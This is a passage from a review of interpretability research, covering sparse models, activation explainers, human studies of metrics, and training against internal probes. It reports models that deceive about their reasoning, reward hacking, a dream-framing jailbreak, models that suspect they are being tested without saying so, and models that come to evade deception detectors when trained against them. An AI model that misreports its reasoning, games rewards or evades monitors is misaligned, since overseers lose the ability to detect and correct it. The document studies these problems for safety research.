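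Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to read because their training text is unnatural and leaves traces. A student learns the behaviour from its teacher's normal answers, which lack those traces. Retraining with the examples in a different order changed little, so chance in training probably isn't the cause. However, they tried this with only one of the three behaviours.

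The task loss only partly determines how interpretable a model is, so adding an interpretability term to the loss can improve interpretability without changing what the model does. But other training choices can also make the model less interpretable, and tests of behaviour won't reveal the change.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to find a training method that is best in general, because the ranking of the seven methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the tool used to read the activations. Mixing in unrelated text, which researchers had expected to hide a behaviour, clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The models were small, had harmless habits and were matched only on how often they showed one behaviour.

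### The cost of sparsity

The main objection to training sparse models is the amount of compute they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model with the same ability. The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing models with equal loss, but a developer with a fixed budget would have to compare a sparse model with a far more capable dense one.

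In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls this "a terrible cost". The same post describes having to pretrain an interpretable model as a downside, which the team accepts because it makes the circuits clean. Preventing neurons from going dead during training could improve efficiency, and so could better software. The replication's code ran about three times faster than OpenAI's public version. But Gao and colleagues think that networks with scattered nonzero weights are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

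The researchers propose using sparse models to study other models. One plan is to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. Another is to train a sparse model together with an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on punctuation in code, had a weaker effect. A bridged model could be limited to a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception, to save compute. But the bridges would also have to be faithful, and two successful edits are weak evidence that they are.

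Other researchers look for kinds of sparsity that need less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active at once and leaves the weights dense. Its main model has an automated interpretability score of 0.866. A moderate increase in width can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a pretrained model and removes most of the connections in its attention layers, while constraining the loss to stay at its original level. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few attention heads.

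These methods answer the objection only in part, because they don't provide what weight sparsity does. When few neurons are active, each may be easy to label, but it can still connect to thousands of others. Sparse attention leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The interpretability score of 0.866 is also weak evidence by itself, because Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random models in many settings. Guide Labs' method has a small overhead, but it explains only the final step, whereas weight sparsity applies to every layer.

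Dense models may also need less training for interpretability than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. If so, models trained the usual way already have some of the sparsity that developers would train for. A fair test would use the same search method to find circuits in dense and sparse models, and require each circuit to predict the full model's behaviour on inputs not used in the search.

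## Experiments that train a second model to explain the first

Developers can train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to explain an existing model without changing it. Several research groups now train language models as explainers, using tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Steinhardt's proposal

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, places this approach between two camps. Ambitious researchers want a full understanding of a network from the bottom up, which he thinks may be impossible. Pragmatic researchers measure their progress on practical safety tasks, but in his view they pay too little attention to how networks combine simple parts into complicated ones. He proposes three steps:

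1. Choose a task that nobody can do well without having learned something important about a network's internals.
2. Train an AI assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what the assistant has learned readable, either by forcing it through a narrow bottleneck or by rewarding explanations during training.

One suitable task is to find the neurons behind a given behaviour. Suppose an assistant must stop a model from apologising by switching off some of its neurons. Doing so cuts the share of answers with apologies from 40% to 5%, but also spoils 10% of the model's arithmetic. If the reward is the intended change minus the damage, the assistant earns 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. This reward can be calculated without anyone judging whether the assistant's account of the neurons sounds right.

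A computer can generate such tasks in huge numbers, so the assistant can keep improving as developers add data and compute. Steinhardt also gives a different reason for wanting sparse features, which is that people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's true units.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Steinhardt's own group built an example, described in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The model under study is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training uses passages of web text, each cut into three consecutive 16-token pieces.

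1. Llama reads the first two pieces. At each token of the middle piece, its fifteenth layer produces an activation a, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The encoder compares a with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that score highest. This short list is the bottleneck.
3. A second set of learned weights turns the list back into numbers that a language model can take as input.
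4. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trainable weights, receives this input and predicts the third piece one token at a time.

In symbols, the encoder computes

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

where TopK sets everything except the 16 largest entries to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

−Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′)

where sₜ is the t-th token of the third piece and a′ stands for the encoded activations of the whole middle piece. The decoder never sees the first two pieces as text, so everything it knows about them has to pass through the concepts.

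Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. The encoder never sees the question, so its list of concepts has to work for any question. A language model also writes a description of every concept, as it would for an SAE feature, so that a person can check which concepts were active for a given answer.

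On questions about age and gender, two attributes excluded from this training, accuracy generally rose with the amount of web text used earlier. With 36 million tokens or more, it was comparable to the accuracy of LatentQA, a similar decoder that takes the full activations as input, with no bottleneck. Replacing the encoder with a separately trained SAE gave poor results, which suggests that the encoder has to be trained together with the decoder.

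Huang and colleagues measured the encoder's readability by the automated interpretability score, which can be high even for random networks, and by how well the best single concept predicts each of many user attributes. Nearly a third of the concepts became inactive in a run of 72 million tokens, so they added a loss term that revives inactive concepts. With this term, both measures rose with more data but began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens. SAEs with 50 active features scored worse than the encoder when both had little data, but overtook it after 36 million tokens.

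The decoder learns to predict the text that really came next on the web page, which may differ from what Llama would have predicted. When Huang and colleagues trained it to match Llama's own probabilities instead, the interpretability metrics seemed to level off earlier. They had expected this to work better, and it looks closer to the goal of explaining Llama. The metrics also levelled off early for SAEs trained to preserve Llama's predictions rather than its activations. The researchers suspect that preserving predictions is too easy a goal, so the encoder soon has little left to learn, but they haven't tested this explanation.

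The decoder can reveal things that Llama doesn't report. In one test, a user asked for a large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When questioned afterwards, Llama tended to claim that it had used clever mathematics, while the decoder often mentioned the shortcut. In another test, a prompt got Llama to write dangerous instructions as part of a character's dream. The decoder identified the harmful request in 50% of cases, and no other method reached 30%. But on a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, so the 16 concepts had left out information present in the activations.

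The concepts sometimes support a surprising answer from the decoder. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept described partly as "legal or formal contexts" was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. The same description also mentions full stops, so it would help to know how often this concept is active on harmless requests. The evidence is better in the case of Llama's mistake that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier research had corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

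### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Other explainers, such as the activation oracle that Szablewski and colleagues used, answer questions directly from the activations, without a list of concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations. They tested it on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

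Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions or answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduce them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation h in a text z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone, and training minimises

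‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 on their scale, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss doesn't require z to be readable, or even to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and added a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes turned to gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. To check for hidden codes in the readable explanations, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

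### Answers that need only the text

All three kinds of explainer can be checked without the usual interpretability metrics. Anyone can compare a prediction with what happened, or a reconstruction with the real activation, so scoring that task doesn't require a second metric to check the first. But a correct prediction is evidence about the model's internals only if the explainer needed those internals to make it.

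In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate explainers. For example, if the model under study reads "United States", the explainer might have to name the country's currency from the activations. Any language model given the words "United States" can answer "dollar". Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama the text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 0.64 over six kinds of question, the same as an explainer trained with LatentQA. With Ministral, the text-only baseline scored 0.68 and the explainer 0.61.

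An explainer doesn't receive the text, but it may be able to reconstruct it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to do this, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. Its average was again about 0.64. The explainer may not work the same way, but these questions can't rule that out. In a further experiment, they gave the explainer knowledge that the model under study lacked, and its answers about that model often came from this knowledge instead.

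A better test is to ask the oracle for something the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as their favourite food and sport, then showed the models a sentence that gave only a person's name. The oracle had never seen the biographies. For the open models, it gave the right detail about 14% of the time, up from 5% before it was trained as an oracle, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles read some of this knowledge from the activations but missed most of it. The secret-word test is also hard to pass from the text alone, since the word never appears there.

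In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to write training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had a language model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but could plausibly be answered from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But the oracles they trained on narrow classification tasks never did better than simple linear probes.

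They also show that a test can easily understate what an oracle can detect. One oracle was right only 50% of the time when asked whether a model was flattering its user, because it nearly always answered "No". But given one random case with flattery and one without, it was more confident in "Yes" for the case with flattery 83% of the time.

How useful the explanations are depends on the model reading them as well as on the question. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, historical period or native language. For nearly every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the writer's text, so the explanations gave it information it couldn't report unaided. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer far more from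 the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model may gain little from the explanations. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, did no better than a baseline that saw only the transcript at answering questions about what a model would have done if the prompt had been different.

### Claims that the activations don't support

Explanations also contain made-up details. An NLA's explanation of a text about Korean history included the false claim that the text named a particular historical source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly constant throughout training, while the quality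 of their writing steadily declined.

Reconstruction does not reliably penalize false claims. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a likely reason: to reconstruct an activation, an explanation has to distinguish it from other activations, and it can do that while getting some of the facts wrong. In tests with a stand-in for the reconstructor, the true explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

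In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that invented claims increased during training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, unlike in Anthropic's experiments. They attribute this to having the reconstructor produce a single best guess. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits activations that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both explanations get the same loss. Their method, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, and rewards the verbaliser for explanations that make the real activation likely. This limited the growth of invented claims and writing defects, and the explanations stayed as useful as before.

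Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. Using it only for the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate without making them vague or hedged, but the NLA became worse at noticing concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

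More training on reconstruction doesn't reliably help either. Every skill that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem and when a text was written, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law. An explanation has limited space, and details that help the reconstructor, such as quotations from the text, may displace details that help an auditor.

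These checks mostly concern claims about the text. Auditors are more interested in claims about what the model is thinking, such as whether it suspects it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an approach similar to the one Cronbach and Meehl recommend for psychological tests. If the explanations track suspicion, they should mention testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, less often after someone rewrites the tests to look realistic, and more or less often when researchers push the activations toward or away from suspicion. All three predictions held, though some differences were small. The explanations indicated suspicion in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of the transcripts in ten of sixteen tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned its suspicion in its answers. The researchers claim only that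 the measure moves in the right direction. On one test, the measure showed less suspicion than the model openly expressed.

### Rewarding useful research

AI systems could also learn to invent interpretability methods. Under one proposal, an agent develops a method and applies it to a model once, without knowing what anyone will use the result for. A second agent then attempts a set of held-out tasks, with the result and without it:

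reward = average over held-out tasks of [gain in performance + c · (compute saved)]

where c sets how much saving compute counts. A good task is expensive to solve by running the model but cheap to score. An example is to predict which of 1,000 training examples would improve the model most. Someone has to find the true answer by brute force, but only once, and can then use it to score any number of methods. Holding the tasks out stops the agent from training a separate probe for each one.

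The proposal rules out tasks that a language model has to grade, because an agent under strong optimisation would learn the grader's biases. This excludes some tasks that matter for safety, such as searching for situations in which a model would behave badly, because someone has to judge what counts as bad. Even the proposal's advocates think the winning method might be a collection of unrelated tricks that gives people no general insight.

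A wider objection is that a method can improve a safety measure without helping anyone understand how the model works. If researchers keep only the methods that improve a measure, they will drop those that uncover real structure but don't beat a simple baseline at anything. Karvonen and colleagues accept that they gave up mechanistic understanding to give their oracles a simple interface. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the verbaliser might describe things the activation doesn't contain.

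But their NLAs have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had inferred from very slight evidence that the user was a native Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language, so the diagnosis no longer depended on trusting the NLA. The diagnosis still didn't explain how the network computes its guess about the user's language.

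Steinhardt answers the objection by arguing that a good enough assistant must itself understand the model, and that people gain some of this understanding through the bottleneck. The text-only baselines show that the first claim holds only for well-chosen tasks. To help with the second, he suggests also rewarding the assistant for how well people perform with its help, with a language model in place of the people. Huang and colleagues already describe their decoder as a very rough stand-in for a human reader, and it can use concepts that would puzzle a person. For example, when Llama's instructions implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis".

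## Studies of whether people understand the results

Most interpretability metrics stand in for a human reader, and so do the language models that grade explanations. Few researchers have asked people directly whether optimising for interpretability made a model easier to understand. Two early studies did so with small models that predict from tables of data, such as census records.

### People inside the optimisation

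Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's performance to decide which model to pick. They searched for the model M that maximises

p(X|M) · p(M)

where p(X|M) is high if M predicts the data X accurately, and p(M) is a prior, a weight that expresses how desirable a model is apart from its fit to the data. The negative logarithm of this product is a task loss plus a penalty, so the prior acts as an interpretability term.

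Designers usually write such a prior as a formula, for example one that favours short decision trees. Lage and colleagues measured theirs. They showed people a decision tree and the details of one case, and asked what the tree would predict. The tree's score on that case was

longest time allowed − average response time

or zero if people took longer than the limit on average. With a limit of 60 seconds, a tree that people can follow in 20 seconds scores 40. The prior p(M) is proportional to the average score over many cases.

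Every value of p(M) requires a user study, so the researchers tried to run as few as possible. They first trained hundreds of trees that met an accuracy threshold, which takes no human time. They asked only eight questions about each tree they tested. After each quiz, a Gaussian process (a statistical method that estimates unknown values from similar known ones) predicted the response times for untested trees, treating trees as similar if they relied on the same features.

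The next quiz used the tree with the lowest value of predicted time minus uncertainty. If the method predicts 20 seconds for one tree, give or take 2, and 23 seconds for another, give or take 8, the search tries the second, because 23 − 8 is less than 20 − 2. It therefore tests trees with uncertain predictions as well as those with low predicted times.

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues compared four formal proxies: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features it uses, the average path length and the average number of features on a path. The best model by one proxy could rank far lower by another. In these simulations, measuring the right quantity on only a few cases could lead to a better model than measuring the wrong one precisely.

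Seven machine learning researchers then took ten rounds of quizzes on census data, and nine took them on data about poisonous mushrooms. Response times fell in both experiments. Without access to the four proxies, the search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. Choosing one proxy in advance might therefore have produced the wrong tree for one of the data sets.

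The evidence is thin, since none of the differences between trees were statistically significant. Practice may explain some of the improvement, although one person who repeated the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. Response time measures how quickly someone can follow a tree, which may have little to do with whether they notice that the tree is wrong. The researchers extended the method to neural networks by fitting a small tree around each input, but they tested this extension only in simulation.

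### A penalty tested on users

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained with a formula and brought in people afterwards. Their method, ExpO, makes a network easier to explain with a local linear model, which estimates how much the prediction would change if each feature of one input changed slightly. LIME produces explanations of this kind. ExpO minimises the average over the training data of

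L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · R(f, xᵢ)

where f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the correct answer and L the task loss. To compute the penalty R, the method does the following:

1. Pick random points near xᵢ.
2. Run the network on them.
3. Fit the linear model that comes closest to the network's outputs.
4. Return the average squared difference between the two.

Suppose the points are −1, 0 and 1. If the network computes 3x, a straight line fits the outputs perfectly and the penalty is zero, however steep the line. If it computes x², the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is flat at 2/3, and the penalty is about 0.22. Unlike the path length of a decision tree, this penalty has a gradient, so training can reduce it without a learned approximation.

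On seven regression data sets, the penalty often cut the error of the explanations on new data by more than half. Plumb and colleagues report that the smallest improvement was about 25%, though a few of their averages improved by less than 20%. Prediction error fell on three data sets and stayed about the same on the other four. On a data set about hospital deaths, explanations improved by at least half with no loss of accuracy.

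In the user study, 60 people recruited online worked with two models that predict house prices, one trained normally and one trained with ExpO. Their task was to raise the predicted price into a target range. At each step they could change one feature by a fixed amount, and then received a new explanation. The researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "Item 7" so that nobody could rely on knowledge of houses.

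Plumb and colleagues excluded six participants who had apparently clicked at random. The remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps to hit the target with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one. Of these participants, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the normal model's and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the normal model said it made the target easier to hit. Plumb and colleagues think these people were helped by lucky jumps, because the normal model's predictions sometimes changed unexpectedly.

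Plumb and colleagues conclude that their metrics remain good proxies for interpretability even after training has optimised them. This is the right thing to test because, under Goodhart's law, optimising a metric should weaken its link to what it stands for. But the study's task closely resembles the metrics, since both reward explanations that correctly predict the effect of a small change. The ExpO model may also be easier to steer because it responds more regularly, whatever explanation people see. A simple program that followed only the explanations also did better with the ExpO model, but a group given scrambled explanations would have tested more clearly whether the explanations helped. The study also compared only two models, so it can't show how strong the penalty can get before it stops helping.

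Lage and colleagues found that which model ranks best depends on the proxy used, and Chanin's later comparison of similar SAEs showed the same for language models. Plumb and colleagues' more hopeful conclusion doesn't hold in general, since Bazzani and Mossing's explanations became worse in some respects while the metric used in training kept improving.

### Six vision models and 377 people

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study with people, compared six vision transformers, which are models that process images. Two learned from labelled images (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images, with or without captions. The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model and chose features that mattered for recognising objects in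 a fixed set of 559 images.

In earlier studies, people saw examples that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this design. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which give little information about the feature. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples. Correcting for these different baselines reversed the ranking of the two models.

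The new study therefore used tasks that had no wrong image for people to rule out. People saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine real images that also activate it, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each image.

- In the localisation task, they clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. A click on a spot with average activity scores 50, and a click on the peak scores 100.
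- In the description task, they wrote what the feature represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. An image-and-text model scored how well the description matched the images (plausibility, where chance is 0.19). A language model scored how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

The team collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 people who passed the quality checks. ViT-S is smaller than the other models, which are all about the same size.

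| Model | Learned from | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

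Every foundation model was less interpretable than ViT-B on all three measures. The result doesn't seem to depend on unstable SAE features. When Colin and colleagues kept only features that reappeared in a second SAE, localisation scores changed by at most 3.3 points and both supervised models stayed ahead. However, choosing features by their importance for recognising objects may favour models trained only to name objects.

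Interpretability had no significant correlation with performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. With only six models, though, a correlation must be at least about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into regions was −0.77, so the data don't rule out a trade-off.

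Two properties did predict interpretability. The first was locality, which means that a feature is active in a small part of the image. Locality correlated with the three measures at 0.82 to 0.99. The second was whether a model groups things into broad categories as people do, for instance by judging a buffalo more similar to a spider than to grass. This correlated with the measures at about 0.85 on one data set, but at 0.6 to 0.71 on a second, where the correlations were not significant. Agreement with people about fine visual differences did not predict interpretability. The study reports more than 30 such correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

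Colin and colleagues suggest training models for both properties, but they only compared existing models and trained none themselves. Their best evidence is that DINOv3, whose training objective promotes local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localisation. The two models may differ in other ways that matter, and the researchers say direct experiments are needed. Rewarding locality would also mean optimising another proxy, since a small active region doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell what the feature represents.

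### Do automated scores match human ratings?

For language models, researchers mostly rely on automated interpretability scores. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared several scoring methods with human performance on 56 SAE features of a small language model. In its intruder task, a rater sees five short passages, without a written description of the feature, and has to find the only one that doesn't activate it. People were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

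| Automated method | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|
| A language model does the intruder task | 0.84 |
| A language model judges whether marked words fit a description | 0.69 |
| A language model judges whether a whole passage fits a description | 0.50 |
| A small model measures how similar the passages are | 0.48 |

The language model's ratings matched people's best when it did the same task, and less well with the two methods that use descriptions, which are common forms of the automated interpretability score. A correlation of 0.50 means one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. The language model usually rated features as less interpretable than people did, which suggests it wasn't finding patterns too subtle for people. However, Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves, and people who know less about SAEs might do worse.

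Several papers from 2026 include smaller checks, usually to justify using a language model as the judge. For *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 features would be active. Their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. Both figures can be right because each person made 450 predictions, or 15 per feature. A 2.7% mismatch is about 12 predictions, which is enough to change the ranking of features with similar scores.

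In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the interpretations of 40 features without seeing the system's scores. One agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions on 38 features and the other on 37. In *RouterInterp* (2026), people agreed with the language model about as often as with each other, though only two people judged each example.

People and language models agree less on harder judgements. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for the quality of a circuit's description but 0.48 for whether a plan to test the explanation was sound. The human judges also agreed less with each other about the plans.

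Some reported agreement means little without knowing how often raters would agree by chance. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), people and GPT-4o rated 100 features from 1 to 5, and most ratings differed by less than 2 points. Two raters picking whole numbers at random would come that close 52% of the time.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more serious problem of this kind in the test items. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, stores tests in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. In passages that activate the feature, the strongest activation is usually on the middle word. Answering "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without reading the description, was right 97.9% of the time when passages that activate the feature and passages that don't were weighted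 equally. The language models were right 83.8% of the time.

Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, and the rule's accuracy would be 88.0% if the marks in non-activating passages were placed at random. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut. But people who judge the same passages see the same clue, so their agreement with a language model doesn't prove that either relied on the description. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the description. On passages cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right descriptions and at 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it used the descriptions.

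A language model can also be too strict as a judge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a human review of 100 explanations that such a judge had scored zero. It reports that only 27.7% were errors by the explainer with no other cause. Other causes included faulty reference labels, mistakes by the judge and features that were active too rarely to describe. The review didn't cover high-scoring explanations, so it doesn't show how often the judge was too lenient.

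### Why asking people doesn't settle the matter

Human ratings don't end the regress of metrics, because people disagree, can misjudge and aren't always available when a designer needs them. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. They had also hoped to use online workers, but in a pilot with 57 responses, the average times for two trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, too close to tell apart given the variation between people. Collecting enough responses for one full search would have cost about $1,000. The researchers recommend testing the people who will use the model, though the results may then not apply to anyone else.

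People can also be confident when they are wrong. In the study of vision models, they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localisation and agreement. Training on people's confidence would therefore have favoured one of the least interpretable models. Plumb and colleagues didn't ask participants how much they trusted the models, because misleading explanations can raise trust. Plausibility ratings have the same weakness, since people may approve an explanation for matching what they expected.

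Even a direct test of understanding needs a standard for scoring the answers. Colin and colleagues scored clicks against heatmaps, which are estimates of where a feature is active. When they made the heatmaps with a second method, ViT-B still came first, but SigLIP fell to last, below DINOv2. The plausibility of a description also depends on an image-and-text model, which the researchers acknowledge has its own biases. Six alternative models gave broadly similar results, but they could share some of those biases.

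*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids new user studies by comparing SAE features with labels that people have already given to images. It also tests whether features respond correctly when one attribute of an image changes. Very large dictionaries could do worse on this test, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. Existing labels are easy to reuse, but they cover only the concepts that someone thought to label.

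New ratings now cost much less to collect. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a description fits a neuron's activity on all images, whereas most earlier studies showed people only the images that activate it most. Having three people check every image in the data set would cost about $600 per explanation. Online workers also made errors on about 13% of images. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, this error rate produces about 130 false reports for each true one.

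Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost to $0.72 per explanation by showing people only the most informative images and combining their answers statistically. They then compared five methods of describing neurons. For one vision model, the methods ranked in the same order by people's answers as by an automated score. For the other, the best method was the same, but one method rose from fourth place to second when the researchers used the human answers without help from a model.

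Even at $0.72 per neuron, checking 100 neurons at each of 100,000 training steps would cost $7.2 million. The savings also depend on SigLIP, the same kind of image-and-text model that supplies the automated score. Its predictions determine which images people see, and in the cheapest version they also influence how much each human answer counts.

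## Practice and dispute: using a model's internals in its own training

An interpretability term rewards a model for being easy to read, as in the training of sparse and concept-labelled models. Developers can also use interpretability in training to change what a model learns. They take a reading of the model's internals, such as a probe's score for deception, and train the model to lower it. The loss can have the familiar form

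minimise L(θ) + λ · s(h)

where h stands for the model's activations and s for the probe's score. But the goal here is an honest model, and readability matters only because the probe depends on it. Models trained against a detector can come to escape it. A developer may then have a model that still deceives and no working probe to reveal this.

### Four ways to use a reading

Neel Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, lists four forms:

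1. Add a probe's score to the loss and let the gradient pass through the probe.
2. Use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. No gradient passes through the probe.
3. Change the activations during training, by adding a steering direction or removing the direction of an unwanted concept.
4. Do any of these and regularly refit the tool to the changed model.

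The second form gives training much less information about the probe than the first. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, explains why this could matter. Suppose a model writes 32 answers to programming tasks, and a probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). If the probe is right 95% of the time, on average fewer than one of the 16 unflagged answers is reward hacking, so rewarding those 16 mostly rewards honest work. The post cites an experiment of this kind that greatly reduced reward hacking and made the probe only slightly less accurate.

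In the comments, the post's author says the most dangerous option is to let the gradient through the probe, and that using the probe's score as a reward is less dangerous. A commenter on Nanda's post suspects the reverse, because the damage from using the score as a reward might spread to more probes. Nanda says he doesn't know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients.

### The case against

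Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two short texts that state the main objection. The first is from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that developers will fail to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts makes thoughts more aligned but also makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect.

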